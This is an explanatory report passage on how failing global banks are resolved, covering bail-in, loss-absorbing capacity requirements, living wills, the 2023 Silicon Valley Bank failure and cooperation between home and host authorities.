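A bail-in does not give the bank any new cash. Depositors who don't trust the new owners can still withdraw their money, so the bank may need to borrow temporarily from the central bank or the government. Under the Key Attributes, authorities may provide temporary public funding on strict conditions and should recover any loss from shareholders, unsecured creditors or, if necessary, the rest of the financial industry.

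A bail-in can take two forms. In an open-bank bail-in, the existing company issues the new shares, as in the table. In a closed-bank bail-in, the authority moves the $950 billion of assets and the $880 billion of deposits to a new company. The old shares and bonds stay in the old company, which the authority liquidates, and the bondholders receive shares in the new one. The Financial Stability Board considers the economic effect largely the same, but the legal steps differ. Issuing the new shares may count as a sale of securities under US law, a difficulty that arose in the bail-in prepared for Credit Suisse.

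### No creditor worse off than in liquidation

A bail-in imposes losses in the same order as a liquidation, but the authority may treat creditors of the same class differently if it explains why and if doing so limits the damage or preserves value for creditors as a whole. For instance, it might pay the firm that runs the bank's computers in full while converting bonds of equal rank into shares.

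However, creditors who receive less than they would have in a liquidation of the whole firm are entitled to compensation for the difference. The safeguard also covers shareholders, according to *FSB Key Attributes*, a short guide from the Bank for International Settlements.

In the example, suppose a liquidator would have had to sell the bank's remaining assets quickly, for $900 billion. If the law puts depositors first, they take $880 billion, the bondholders share $20 billion and the shareholders get nothing. After the bail-in, the bondholders own shares with a book value of $70 billion. Even if investors will pay only half of that, the bondholders' shares are worth $35 billion, so nobody is worse off than in liquidation.

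The result changes if a patient liquidator could have raised $945 billion. The depositors would then have received $880 billion, the bondholders their full $60 billion and the shareholders $5 billion. If the bondholders' new shares are worth $35 billion and the old shares have been cancelled, the bondholders can claim $25 billion and the old shareholders $5 billion. The compensation therefore depends on an estimate of a liquidation that never happened. Under the Key Attributes, each country decides who pays it.

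Creditors can go to court, but if the authority acted lawfully and in good faith, the law should offer them compensation rather than let a judge reverse the authority's decisions. By the time a court ruled, other people would have bought the new shares and lent to the bank.

### The debt that must already be there

A bail-in needs enough debt that the authority can cut or convert without harming depositors or trading partners. Banks had no reason to issue more of this debt than they needed. According to the consultancy Management Solutions (2017), the G20 leaders asked the FSB for proposals at their 2013 summit in St Petersburg. The resulting standard for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which the FSB (2015) issued in November 2015, sets minimum amounts of capital and long-term debt for each G-SIB. A bank has to meet two of these minimums at once.

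| Minimum TLAC | From 2019 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk-weighted assets | 16% | 18% |
| Share of leverage exposure | 6% | 6.75% |

Leverage exposure is roughly the bank's total assets and commitments, not weighted for risk. The standard includes it because a very large bank can have few risk-weighted assets. G-SIBs from emerging economies had until January 2025 to meet the 2019 minimums and have until January 2028 to meet the 2022 ones.

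The bank in the example has $120 billion of equity and bail-in debt. That is 30% of its risk-weighted assets and 12% of its total assets, well above the minimums of 18% and 6.75%. A bank of the same size that held only the minimum would have $72 billion, because 18% of $400 billion in risk-weighted assets is more than 6.75% of $1,000 billion in total assets. After a loss of $50 billion it would have $22 billion left, or 5.5% of its risk-weighted assets. That is above the 4.5% of ordinary equity that international rules require, but not by much for a bank that has just failed. Capital buffers, which come on top of the TLAC minimum, would give it some more room.

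The FSB estimated that the standard would raise interest rates for the average borrower by 0.022 to 0.032 percentage points. It put the yearly cost at 0.02% to 0.028% of GDP and the yearly benefit, from fewer and cheaper crises, at 0.15% or more. The cost estimate is based on what banks pay to borrow. The benefit is harder to estimate because the figure depends on the assumption that authorities will impose the losses.

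The TLAC standard applies only to G-SIBs, but many countries have gone further. The FSB (2024) reports that the European Union, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom can set loss-absorbing requirements for any bank that might be critical in failure. Canada, Mexico and Switzerland set them for banks that are important at home, and Japan does so for some of its domestically important banks. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic had no such requirement, and the FSB concluded that long-term debt would have helped in all three cases.

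### Loss-absorbing funds inside foreign subsidiaries

A global bank usually sells its bail-in debt from the parent company, but the losses may occur in a subsidiary on another continent. The host authority there wants assurance that the parent will send the subsidiary money, since Lehman's parent stopped sending money to its subsidiaries.

Under internal TLAC, the parent puts money into its foreign subsidiary beforehand by buying shares and special debt from it. If the subsidiary suffers a large loss, this debt is written down or converted into shares, and the loss moves up to the parent. The subsidiary stays open and keeps its licence, customers and contracts. The home authority can then bail in the parent's own bonds, which outside investors hold.

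Host authorities decide which local subsidiaries are important enough to need internal TLAC, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The amount is between 75% and 90% of what the subsidiary would need if it were a separate G-SIB. Banks unsuccessfully asked the FSB to keep it at the lower end of that range. The home authority has a say in when the debt is converted. In its *Guiding Principles on the Internal Total Loss-absorbing Capacity of G-SIBs*, the FSB sought views on how long that authority should have to consent.

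Whether hosts ask for 75% or 90% can decide whether a subsidiary survives. Consider a parent with three foreign subsidiaries, each with risk-weighted assets of $100 billion. At 18%, the group needs $54 billion of TLAC, and each subsidiary would need $18 billion on its own. If the hosts ask for 75% of that, each subsidiary holds $13.5 billion and the parent keeps $13.5 billion to use where it is needed. A subsidiary that loses $25 billion can then cover the loss from its own funds and the parent's reserve.

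If the hosts ask for 90%, each subsidiary holds $16.2 billion and the parent keeps only $5.4 billion. The same loss now exceeds the combined funds of the subsidiary and the parent by $3.4 billion, while the other two subsidiaries hold $32.4 billion that they don't need. Davis Polk (2017), another law firm, argued that host authorities may harm themselves by keeping assets within their borders, since losses are unlikely to fall where the funds are. A host authority might reply that, after Lehman, it cannot count on the parent's reserve at all.

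### Single and multiple point of entry

An authority also has to choose which company in the group to put into resolution. With a single point of entry, one authority, normally the home authority, uses its powers on one company, either the top company or another, and the rest of the group carries on as before. With multiple points of entry, two or more authorities each resolve a separate part of the group, known as a resolution group, and those parts may end up with different owners.

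Under Credit Suisse's single-point-of-entry plan, the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, would have converted the Swiss parent company's bonds, and the subsidiaries in London and New York would have stayed open. HSBC has planned for multiple points of entry, with separate resolution groups for Europe, Asia and the United States.

| | Single point of entry | Multiple points of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Named example | Credit Suisse | HSBC |
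| Who acts | Usually the home authority | An authority for each resolution group |
| Where outside investors hold the bail-in debt | At the top company | At the head of each resolution group |
| What holds the group together | Internal TLAC and support from the parent | Nothing has to; the parts can separate |
| Main condition | Host authorities leave the subsidiaries alone | Each part can run without the others |

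A single point of entry suits a bank that runs as one firm, with a central treasury and shared systems, because the authorities don't have to split these up over a weekend. The approach requires enough loss-absorbing debt at the parent, enough internal TLAC at the subsidiaries, and a way to move cash around the group. Host authorities must also trust the home authority, because a host that seizes local assets can take a subsidiary out of the plan.

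Multiple points of entry require less trust in a crisis but more preparation. Each part needs its own funding, its own bail-in debt, and computer systems and staff that keep working when another part fails. A bank whose foreign subsidiaries take deposits and lend locally may already be close to meeting these requirements. The parts must also not depend on one another's debt. If the Asian group has bought $10 billion of the European group's bail-in bonds, a European failure would cost it that money just when it might be in trouble itself. The Asian group therefore has to deduct the $10 billion from its own TLAC, according to an analysis on the legal news service Mondaq.

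Lehman fitted neither model, since it ran as one firm but failed country by country.

### Making an order count in another country

A resolution order is an act of one government, and courts in other countries need not enforce it. English law governed some of the Credit Suisse bonds that FINMA prepared to convert. English courts have traditionally held that a foreign proceeding cannot cancel a debt under English law unless the creditor accepts that proceeding. Without further legal protection, an investor could have sued in London for money that FINMA had written off.

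Many countries solve this by statute. Under the Key Attributes, a country should have a quick procedure for either recognising a foreign order or using its own powers to the same effect. The host can make recognition depend on fair treatment of creditors. In the United Kingdom, for example, the Bank of England decides with the Treasury's approval, and may refuse if recognition would threaten British financial stability or if British creditors would be treated worse. The FSB also lets a host authority act alone if the home authority does nothing or neglects the host's stability, but the host should warn the home authority first.

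Where the law is missing or uncertain, a contract can partly make up for it. A bank that sells bonds under foreign law can include a clause in which the buyer accepts a bail-in by the bank's home authority. A foreign court then only has to enforce the contract. European Union law requires banks to include such clauses in many contracts governed by the law of non-EU countries. But a clause covers only the contract that contains it, and banks have had difficulty getting some suppliers and trading partners to agree.

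Derivatives needed a separate solution, because large banks have thousands of contracts with one another, many under English or New York law. In November 2014 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which writes the industry's standard contract, published a resolution stay protocol. By signing it once, a firm changes its contracts with every other signatory. The signatories agree to respect a stay imposed in each other's home countries, whatever law governs the contract. The protocol also limits their right to terminate a trade because a parent that guaranteed it has gone bankrupt, as happened at Lehman.

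Eighteen large banks signed the protocol at the start. In a letter, the IIF and GFMA, two associations of financial firms, described it as one of the essentials of credible resolution. Investment funds had less reason to sign, because they would give up a right and get little in return. American regulators responded in 2017 by requiring the largest banks to put similar limits in their contracts, so a fund that refused would have to trade elsewhere. Hong Kong has its own stay rules, and its monetary authority reported in April 2025 on how banks were applying them.

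### How far countries have got

According to the FSB's January 2026 report, the basic laws are mostly in place. Most FSB members have regimes that match the Key Attributes, and the 29 banks on the 2024 G-SIB list have been through a tenth round of assessments. Home and host authorities were broadly satisfied with the banks' TLAC, but less satisfied with bail-in across borders, access to funding in resolution, and plans for winding down trading books and restructuring a bank afterwards.

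Some of the laws have gaps. China's bail-in power excludes senior debt unless the bond has a clause that allows it, and Singapore has a similar limit. Japan moves a failed bank's business to a bridge institution and liquidates the rest, and the FSB is not sure that creditors' claims turn into shares as the standard requires. India's powers do not extend to state-owned banks. The FSB bases its comparison largely on what the authorities report about themselves, and it warns that having a power in law does not mean a resolution will work.

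The FSB planned no major changes to its standards for 2026 because it sees the remaining problems as problems of implementation. Its task force on cross-border bail-in is working on securities law, recognition and the practical steps of exchanging bonds for shares. The FSB also planned to review how governments would lend to a bank in resolution. Selling a failed bank across borders is also difficult because regulators in several countries may have to approve the buyer in time.

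Authorities have also often chosen not to use these powers. The FSB lists banks with more than $10 billion of assets that have received public help or gone into resolution since 2016. The six largest are Credit Suisse, First Republic, Silicon Valley Bank, China's Hengfeng Bank, Italy's Monte dei Paschi di Siena and Germany's NORD/LB. Only the two American banks went into resolution. The Italian state put €5.4 billion of capital into Monte dei Paschi, and NORD/LB's public owners invested €2.8 billion.

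These cases are more relevant to the third premise, that authorities will use their powers in a crisis, than to whether the powers work. Some of the banks had little bail-in debt, and a government may have good reasons to help a bank it already partly owns. But Credit Suisse had bail-in debt, a resolution plan and the support of foreign authorities, and no authority has yet bailed in a G-SIB.

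## Living wills, what they contain and whether they are used

An authority can carry out a transfer or a bail-in over a weekend only if it already knows which companies in the group matter, what they owe and who runs their computers. Lehman's administrators had to work this out after the bankruptcy. Living wills are meant to provide this information in advance. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang 2026, Iowa Law Review) traces the name to a June 2009 speech by Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England.

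### Who writes the plan

In the United States, the bank writes its own living will. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the parent companies of large banking groups to explain periodically how they could fail without harming the country's financial stability. Congress originally set the threshold at $50 billion of assets and raised it to $250 billion in 2018. The plan has to work under ordinary bankruptcy law, because the government keeps the FDIC's special procedure in reserve. In an American bankruptcy, the company's own managers usually decide when to file and propose a plan to the court, so it makes some sense to ask them how they would do it. Gould (2026) accepts this reasoning in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, a speech to banking lawyers, but attacks most of what regulators have built on it. Gould supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency and also sits on the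 FDIC's board.

When deposit-taking banks fail, they go to the FDIC rather than the bankruptcy courts. Since 2012 the FDIC has required large ones to file a separate plan for failure. It asked 21 banks for such plans in 2022. According to the FDIC, each plan should give depositors quick access to their insured money, get the most for the bank's assets and keep creditors' losses small. A large banking group may have to file both kinds of plan.

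In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a public authority writes the resolution plan. The Single Resolution Board does this for the largest banks in the euro area, and the Bank of England does it for British banks. The banks supply the information the authority needs and write only a recovery plan, which sets out how they would save themselves. American regulators assess resolution plans that the banks write, while European regulators mostly judge whether a bank could do what the authority's plan requires.

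American plans have a confidential part and a public part (Federal Register, 2023). Between July 2012 and December 2023, 163 institutions filed 914 plans with the FDIC, according to Zhang. Regulators at first wanted a new plan every year, but the most complex banks now file every two years and the others every three. Banks told the US Government Accountability Office, in an early review cited by Zhang, that a year's planning took between 55,000 and about a million hours of work and cost between $500,000 and $105 million.

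### What a plan contains

An American plan starts by sorting the group's activities. Critical operations, the American term for critical functions, are those whose interruption would threaten the country's financial stability. Core business lines are those whose failure would badly hurt the firm's revenue, profit or value. A payments service with thin margins might be critical without being a core business line. The plan then names the material entities, the group companies that these activities depend on.

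The next part of a living will is a map of the group, showing who owns each company, what each owes, which companies have guaranteed one another's debts, and who holds the collateral. The New York Fed had no such map of Lehman in September 2008.

The plan must also estimate how much cash each company would need. The total for the whole group is a poor guide to these needs, as the table illustrates with an invented group's position over a month of heavy withdrawals.

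| $ billion | Cash available | Cash needed | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York subsidiary | 45 | 30 | +15 |
| London subsidiary | 20 | 38 | −18 |
| Tokyo subsidiary | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Parent | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| Whole group | 105 | 85 | +20 |

New York's supervisor may refuse to let the New York company's surplus leave, so the group may not be able to use all of the $20 billion it seems to have to spare. The parent would then have to cover London and Tokyo by itself, which would take $20 billion of its $25 billion. If London needed about 13% more than estimated, that would use up the remaining $5 billion.

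The parent must also give its subsidiaries the money before it files for bankruptcy, because once it files, a court would protect its remaining assets for its own creditors. Suppose the subsidiaries need $20 billion, and the parent's $25 billion surplus shrinks by $2 billion a day in a run. After two days the parent has $21 billion and can still provide the money, but after three days it has only $19 billion. The directors would have to file by the end of the second day, while the parent could still pay its debts. Large American banks write such triggers into their internal rules, and some, including JPMorgan Chase, have set up a funding company contractually bound to support the subsidiaries.

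A plan also has to list the staff and systems that the group's companies share, as Lehman's companies did, and explain how these services would continue. Banks commonly put them in a separate service company that holds enough cash to cover several months' costs, so that it can keep working whichever sister company fails.

The bank must also explain in the plan how it would transfer or wind down its derivatives, how long this would take and what it would cost. The plan lists the remaining obstacles to an orderly failure and what the bank is doing about them.

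### How regulators have graded the plans

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC read the plans and can jointly declare one "not credible". If the bank doesn't fix the plan in time, they can impose stricter capital or liquidity requirements or limit the bank's growth. After two more years, they can order it to sell parts of its business. The agencies call a weakness that could lead to these penalties a "deficiency". A "shortcoming" is a less serious weakness that the bank should fix in its next plan.

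Eleven large American and foreign banks filed the first plans in 2012. In August 2014 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC criticised the second round for making optimistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and foreign regulators would behave, and for not proposing changes to the banks' own structures. The FDIC's board found the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not make the same finding, so the agencies could not impose penalties. They asked the banks for simpler structures, a stay on derivatives contracts and better data.

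In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the plans of five of the eight American G-SIBs: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Gould complains that the agencies had never published the standards the banks failed to meet. At the same time, the agencies issued guidance on capital, liquidity and corporate structure for the 2017 plans. The banks largely followed it, placing more money with their subsidiaries and taking a possible failure into account when choosing their legal structures.

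Wells Fargo is the only large bank the agencies have penalized over its living will. In December 2016 they decided that the bank had not adequately fixed its plan and barred it from setting up foreign banking companies or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the ban the following April, after the bank submitted a better plan. No bank has had to sell a business because of its living will.

In June 2024 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC found shortcomings in Bank of America's, Citigroup's, Goldman Sachs's and JPMorgan Chase's plans for unwinding their derivatives. The FDIC rated Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, the more serious finding, but the Federal Reserve disagreed, so it counted as a shortcoming. In May 2026 the two agencies published letters on the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones, and found no shortcomings or deficiencies. Comptroller of the Currency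 Jonathan Gould abstained from the vote to release the letters, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026).

The better grades show that the banks have learned what the agencies want, and probably that they know their own corporate groups better. It is harder to judge from a document written over years whether the plan would survive a run.

### Silicon Valley Bank

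Silicon Valley Bank served venture capital funds and the technology companies they invest in. After three years of very fast growth, it had $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. In 2021 it crossed the $100 billion threshold above which the FDIC then wanted a plan, and it filed its first in December 2022. The public part gave information as of 31 December 2021 (Silicon Valley Bank, 2022), which was more than fourteen months old when the bank failed in March 2023. The plan let the FDIC choose between selling the bank whole and selling it in parts. FDIC staff were still reviewing it when the bank failed.

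On Wednesday 8 March the bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of some $1.8 billion and was trying to raise capital. Its share price fell 60% the next day. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured. Its customers belonged to a small network of investors and companies, and most had accounts at other banks ready to receive the money. The Financial Stability Board reports that they withdrew over $40 billion on Thursday and were about to take another $100 billion on Friday morning, together almost three quarters of its deposits at the end of 2022. The bank had set no daily limit on withdrawals. In 2022 it had not tested whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it lacked the collateral arrangements to do so quickly.

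California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, and put the FDIC in charge. The FDIC had not had time to look for a buyer, so it moved the insured deposits to a temporary bank. It promised uninsured depositors a part payment within a week and a certificate for the rest. A technology company with $10 million in its account did not know how much of its money it would get back, or when.

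US law normally requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The systemic risk exception lifts this requirement if the cheapest resolution would seriously damage the economy. Two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's must agree, along with the Treasury Secretary, who consults the president. They invoked the exception on 12 March for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day. The FDIC then protected every depositor at both banks and opened two bridge banks. The Federal Reserve offered other banks loans of up to a year against the face value of their safe securities, even where rising interest rates had cut the market value.

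According to Zhang, the failure cost the FDIC's fund about $20 billion. The Financial Stability Board attributes $14.2 billion of the loss to protecting uninsured deposits. The banking industry repays that part through a special charge.

First Republic failed on 1 May. The three banks had filed very different amounts of planning.

| | Silicon Valley Bank | Signature Bank | First Republic Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
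| Total assets | $209 billion | $110 billion | About $230 billion |
| Plan with the FDIC | First, filed December 2022 | None, first due June 2023 | Third, filed around December 2022 |
| Systemic risk exception | Yes | Yes | No |
| From closure to sale | Two weeks | One week | Same day |

Signature Bank, which had no plan, sold faster than Silicon Valley Bank, but it was also the smallest of the three, and the FDIC kept about $60 billion of its loans. First Republic sold quickly in large part because its trouble had been public for seven weeks. Three banks are too few to show whether plans help, but these cases give little sign that filing one made the FDIC's job easier.

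The FDIC's own practice did help. Its staff had written general playbooks for bridge banks and rehearsed them on simulated failures, so everyone knew what to do. The banks' plans were a useful introduction to their business, but the staff had not had time to check them. Silicon Valley Bank was also slow to produce the information that bidders needed. *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2025), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that the FDIC's preparations before the failures were "not sufficiently mature to facilitate consistently efficient response efforts" in a crisis. Gould notes that the watchdog partly blamed a halt to bank plans between 2018 and 2021 and a shortage of staff to review them.

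### The sale of the British subsidiary

Silicon Valley Bank had worked in Britain for about ten years, at first through a branch, which is legally part of the parent bank. In 2022, because of the branch's growth and British supervisors' policy, it became a separate subsidiary, Silicon Valley Bank UK, with its own capital and about £11.6 billion of assets. The Bank of England judged that the subsidiary performed no critical functions, so the plan was to put it into an insolvency procedure for banks.

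On Friday 10 March 2023, customers withdrew about 30% of Silicon Valley Bank UK's deposits in five to six hours. The subsidiary ran on its American parent's technology and could not have survived alone. The Bank of England announced that it would put the subsidiary into insolvency unless new information arrived, which prompted potential buyers to come forward. The subsidiary tried to arrange its own sale over the weekend. When that failed, the Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell the company to HSBC for £1. Its customers, concentrated among British technology companies, still had access to their accounts on Monday.

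The Bank of England also wrote off the special debt and capital instruments that the American parent held in the subsidiary, so the parent's creditors lost whatever the British company might have sold for in a calmer sale. HSBC later booked a gain of about $1.5 billion on the purchase. British and American authorities had worked together for years and coordinated to keep the systems running. The bank had no crisis management group, but the FDIC used contacts from the groups for larger banks.

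The plan was insolvency, but the Bank of England instead sold the British company, which had its own shares. A sale would have been much harder a year earlier, when the business was still a branch and would have passed to the FDIC with the rest of the American bank.

### The critics

Gould has written resolution plans and checked banks' liquidity models for them. He thinks the models rely too heavily on assumptions, and that the plans are too long and cumbersome to be useful when a bank fails. He also argues that Congress never clearly authorised the separate plans for deposit-taking banks, and that the FDIC should not ask a bank how to do the FDIC's own job. He would drop the separate plans and ask parent companies for new plans only every five to ten years.

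Gould cites the law professor Michael Ohlrogge's estimate that failed banks have cost the FDIC at least $45 billion more than necessary over fifteen years, and worries that planning contributed to the excess. The estimate cannot show that it did, because by Zhang's count 373 banks with less than $10 billion of assets have failed since 2010, and banks of that size do not file living wills.

Zhang objects that resolving one bank in a panic cannot calm depositors who fear for all of them. In March 2023 nobody could quickly tell whether Silicon Valley Bank's trouble was unique to it or shared by every bank with bonds that had lost value. He argues that officials in that position will choose a guarantee, which is familiar, over a method nobody has tried on a large bank. His other main example is Switzerland's decision a week later not to use Credit Suisse's resolution plan.

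His account of Silicon Valley Bank overstates the case. He writes that regulators threw out the playbook, but they sold the bank as a business, which was one of the options in its plan. He also regards the failure as a perfect opportunity for the Dodd-Frank tools, but the bank was too small for a section 165(d) plan, and the FDIC's Dodd-Frank procedure excludes insured banks. The tools could have applied only to the parent company, which filed for ordinary bankruptcy on 17 March without causing much further alarm. His argument about the panic still holds, because officials had to guarantee all the deposits to stop it.

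Zhang and Gould draw opposite conclusions. Zhang wants Congress to lower the Dodd-Frank threshold to between $10 billion and $50 billion, so that the authorities can practise on banks whose failure is less frightening. A $25 billion threshold would cover at least 85 banking groups. He compares this practice to the experience of the Federal Reserve, which took nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes in the 2008 crisis and two months to set up thirteen in the pandemic.

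Defenders of living wills point to benefits that don't depend on anyone carrying out the plan. *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*, a note from Patomak Global Partners, a consultancy that advises banks on such matters, mentions simpler legal structures, more timely and complete data, and better preparation for other disruptions. Zhang accepts that the effect exists but thinks it is tiny, since updating a tenth plan costs a bank little. Gould complains that the guidance has made banks reshape their groups and set aside money. If he is right, the plans have had a considerable effect on the largest banks, and the dispute is whether it was worth the cost.

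The FSB sees "execution gaps rather than policy gaps". It set the policy, so it has an interest in this view. A gap in execution alone can make a plan fail.

### Testing whether a bank could do it

Regulators have responded by asking banks to show that they can do what their plans assume. A test might require a bank to value its assets within days, fill an online data room for bidders, or show how it would keep its access to payment systems. The FDIC added such tests to its rule for deposit-taking banks in 2024, along with a new standard for judging whether a plan is credible, according to Davis Polk (2024). In April 2025 the FDIC narrowed the plans to the information it would need to sell a bank over a weekend or run it briefly. The Single Resolution Board published guidance on testing in September 2025, covering methods, governance and how banks should follow up on the results.

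The FSB reports that many G-SIBs have rehearsed parts of a resolution, such as a bail-in or the wind-down of a trading book. Some can report their cash position in less than two days. This is an improvement, but a two-day delay would still be too long in a run like the one at Silicon Valley Bank, which lost over $40 billion in deposits in one day and closed within two days.

Under the Bank of England's Resolvability Assessment Framework, the major British banks assess their own resolvability and publish a summary, and the Bank of England then publishes its view of each. In the first round, in June 2022, it found shortcomings at HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. A second round followed in August 2024. For the third, banks must report by October 2026 and publish by June 2027. The Bank of England will focus on whether they could keep doing business during a resolution and restructure afterwards.

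Unlike a confidential letter, publication gives investors and customers a reason to press a bank to improve. It also puts the authority's judgement on record, so everyone could see the mistake if a bank it had called resolvable then failed badly.

### Plans, powers and the second premise

The second premise was that powers and plans agreed in advance reduce the harm of a failure. In March 2023 the powers helped much more than the plans. The FDIC could move deposits to a bridge bank without anyone's consent, and the Bank of England could sell a company whose owner had just failed. The FDIC's rehearsed routines and the decision to make the British business a separate company also helped. The bank's own plan added little, though it was a first attempt that nobody had finished checking.

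Financial backing also mattered. The American depositors were safe on Monday because the government had guaranteed their deposits, which no living will could have done. In Britain, a rich buyer reassured depositors.

The evidence on living wills for the largest banks is indirect. These banks are better organised than Lehman was and know more about where their cash is, and they and their regulators have found and fixed weaknesses during the planning. But nobody has yet used a living will to resolve a G-SIB, so the harm that the plans would prevent remains an estimate. A living will for an AI developer would have less legal support, because no American agency has the power to move such a company's business into a bridge institution.

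## Crisis management groups and the conflict between home and host authorities

A global bank's living will usually assumes that several governments will act together on the same weekend. The home authority might write down the parent's debt on Sunday, but that does little good if officials in London or Tokyo have already frozen the local subsidiary's cash. Under the Key Attributes, the home authority and main host authorities of every G-SIB should therefore maintain a standing crisis management group (CMG) to prepare for that bank's failure.

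### Who meets, and how often

A CMG should include the supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and deposit insurers of each country where the bank has a company that matters to its resolution. Actual groups are often smaller. In 2020 the FSB asked the authorities of twelve jurisdictions, counting the euro area as one, how they ran their groups. According to the FSB's *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2021), resolution authorities and supervisors generally attend, but only some groups include central banks, deposit insurers or finance ministries.

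The home authority runs the group. It sets the membership criteria and the agenda, and often circulates notes after meetings. Every group meets at least once a year, many for a full day, and some add video calls on a single subject, such as how the bank would value its assets in a crisis. The bank usually sends managers to report on its progress. In some groups the officials discuss the report among themselves before questioning the managers, and the home authority may follow up with a letter listing the group's priorities. Host authorities usually see a summary of the home authority's resolution plan.

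All twelve respondents said that the crisis management groups had achieved their aims. This is weak evidence, because the respondents were the authorities that run the groups and sit in them. They also suggested sharing information more often and in more depth, and testing whether their arrangements would work.

### What the members sign

Each group should have a cooperation agreement for its bank. Under the FSB's *Essential Elements of Institution-Specific Cross-border Cooperation Agreements*, an annex to the Key Attributes, the agreement names the authorities that sign it and the parts of the bank it covers. It starts from a presumption that the authorities will cooperate if the bank goes into resolution.

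The agreement should also set out how members share information before and during a crisis. Supervisors work under secrecy laws, so they often need a specific legal permission, known as a gateway, to send a bank's data abroad. The agreement identifies the gateways in each country's law and the protections the recipient must give the data. The home authority should inform and consult the hosts before it takes any significant step, and a host should do the same before it acts alone.

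By 2021 most crisis management groups had a cooperation agreement. The others met and exchanged information while they were still drafting theirs, so secrecy laws and officials' willingness to cooperate seem to matter more than the agreement itself.

Cooperation agreements between home and host authorities are not legally binding. If a host freezes the local subsidiary's cash without warning, the home authority can complain, but it cannot enforce the agreement in court to get the cash released. In *Bank Resolution and the Structure of Global Banks*, Bolton and Oehmke (2018) note that supervisors typically end such memoranda with an article preserving each country's sovereignty. They think a binding treaty on bank resolution is unlikely soon.

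### Why a host may take the local assets

A host authority answers to its own government and must protect local depositors. It can reach the subsidiary's cash, but the parent may not keep its promise to help, as happened with Lehman's London company. A home authority can be just as biased toward its own country. Bolton and Oehmke note that if investors in the home country hold most of the parent's bonds, the home authority may let a foreign subsidiary fail so that those investors recover more.

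Suppose a failing bank has $10 billion of spare cash in its home country and $10 billion in a host country. Each country's authority can leave its $10 billion with the bank or seize it for local creditors. A dollar left with the bank is worth $1.50 to creditors, because the bank can wait for borrowers to repay instead of selling their loans at a discount. Creditors in the two countries share that $1.50 equally, so each $10 billion left with the bank gives each country's creditors $7.5 billion.

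| Recovered by home / host creditors, $ billion | Host leaves its cash | Host seizes its cash |
|---|---|---|
| Home leaves its cash | 15 / 15 | 7.5 / 17.5 |
| Home seizes its cash | 17.5 / 7.5 | 10 / 10 |

The host's creditors get $2.5 billion more if the host seizes its cash, whatever the home authority does. The same is true for the home authority and its creditors. If both seize, each country's creditors recover $10 billion instead of the $15 billion they would get if both cooperated. Meetings and better information would not help here, because an authority certain of the other's cooperation would still gain by seizing.

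The calculation changes if a seizure also breaks up the bank. Suppose the two halves share computers and a treasury, and splitting them costs creditors in each country $3 billion, whichever authority seizes first.

| Recovered by home / host creditors, $ billion | Host leaves its cash | Host seizes its cash |
|---|---|---|
| Home leaves its cash | 15 / 15 | 4.5 / 14.5 |
| Home seizes its cash | 14.5 / 4.5 | 7 / 7 |

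An authority now does better by leaving its cash in place if it expects the other to do the same, because it gets $15 billion rather than $14.5 billion. If it expects the other to seize cash, it does better by seizing too, and gets $7 billion rather than $4.5 billion. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. A crisis management group helps because officials who have worked together for years, and know how the other side makes decisions, have better grounds for trusting it.

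Authorities also deal with one another repeatedly. If the Bank of England seized JPMorgan Chase's assets in London, for example, American officials could later do the same to HSBC's in New York. That threat restrains countries that have global banks of their own. A small host country without one has less to fear from retaliation, and in a severe crisis any official may care more about the coming week than about the next bank failure.

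### Bolton and Oehmke's model

Bolton and Oehmke ask when national authorities would let money go abroad, as a single-point-of-entry resolution may require. Their model has one bank with a subsidiary in each of two countries. Each subsidiary relies partly on short-term lenders, who run if the subsidiary cannot cover what it owes them. Only shares and long-term debt can safely absorb losses.

In a bad year both subsidiaries earn little, but one also receives an extra sum, Δ. Nobody knows in advance which one, so the group can count on the money but neither subsidiary can. The two also share services such as cash management, so each loses part of its value if the group splits. The bank can avoid that loss by paying for duplicate systems beforehand.

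If one authority governed both countries, a single point of entry would always be better than separate resolutions. The authority could give half of Δ to the subsidiary that missed out. The bank would then need less loss-absorbing capital, could offer more of the short-term debt that customers value, such as deposits, and would keep its shared services.

Bolton and Oehmke then give each country its own regulator, who cares only about that country. The arrangement can now fail in two ways.

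Agreement on a single point of entry may fail before any crisis, because one country expects to pay more often than it receives. Suppose Δ is $20 billion, so the transfer is $10 billion, and a bad year has a 10% chance. If the extra money is in the home country four times out of five, the home country has an 8% chance of paying $10 billion and a 2% chance of receiving it. Its expected net cost is $0.6 billion. It will agree to a single point of entry only if an integrated bank benefits it by more than that.

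The arrangement may also fail during the crisis. The regulator that has the extra money compares the transfer with what its own subsidiary would lose if the group split, and keeps the money if

Δ/2 > (1 − λ)pV.

Here *V* is the value of the subsidiary's future business, *p* is the probability that it will have that business, and *λ* is the share of the value that survives a split. Suppose *pV* is $40 billion. If 80% survives, a split costs the subsidiary $8 billion, which is less than the $10 billion transfer, so the regulator keeps the money. If only 70% survives, a split costs $12 billion, and the regulator pays. When a regulator refuses, the other subsidiary faces a run, and the authorities must choose between a disorderly liquidation and a bailout. The countries would then have done better to plan separate resolutions from the start.

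Letting the reluctant country's subsidiary issue more short-term debt might win that country over in the first case, but it would make the other regulator more likely to refuse a transfer. The subsidiary would need a larger transfer in the years when the extra money landed in the other country.

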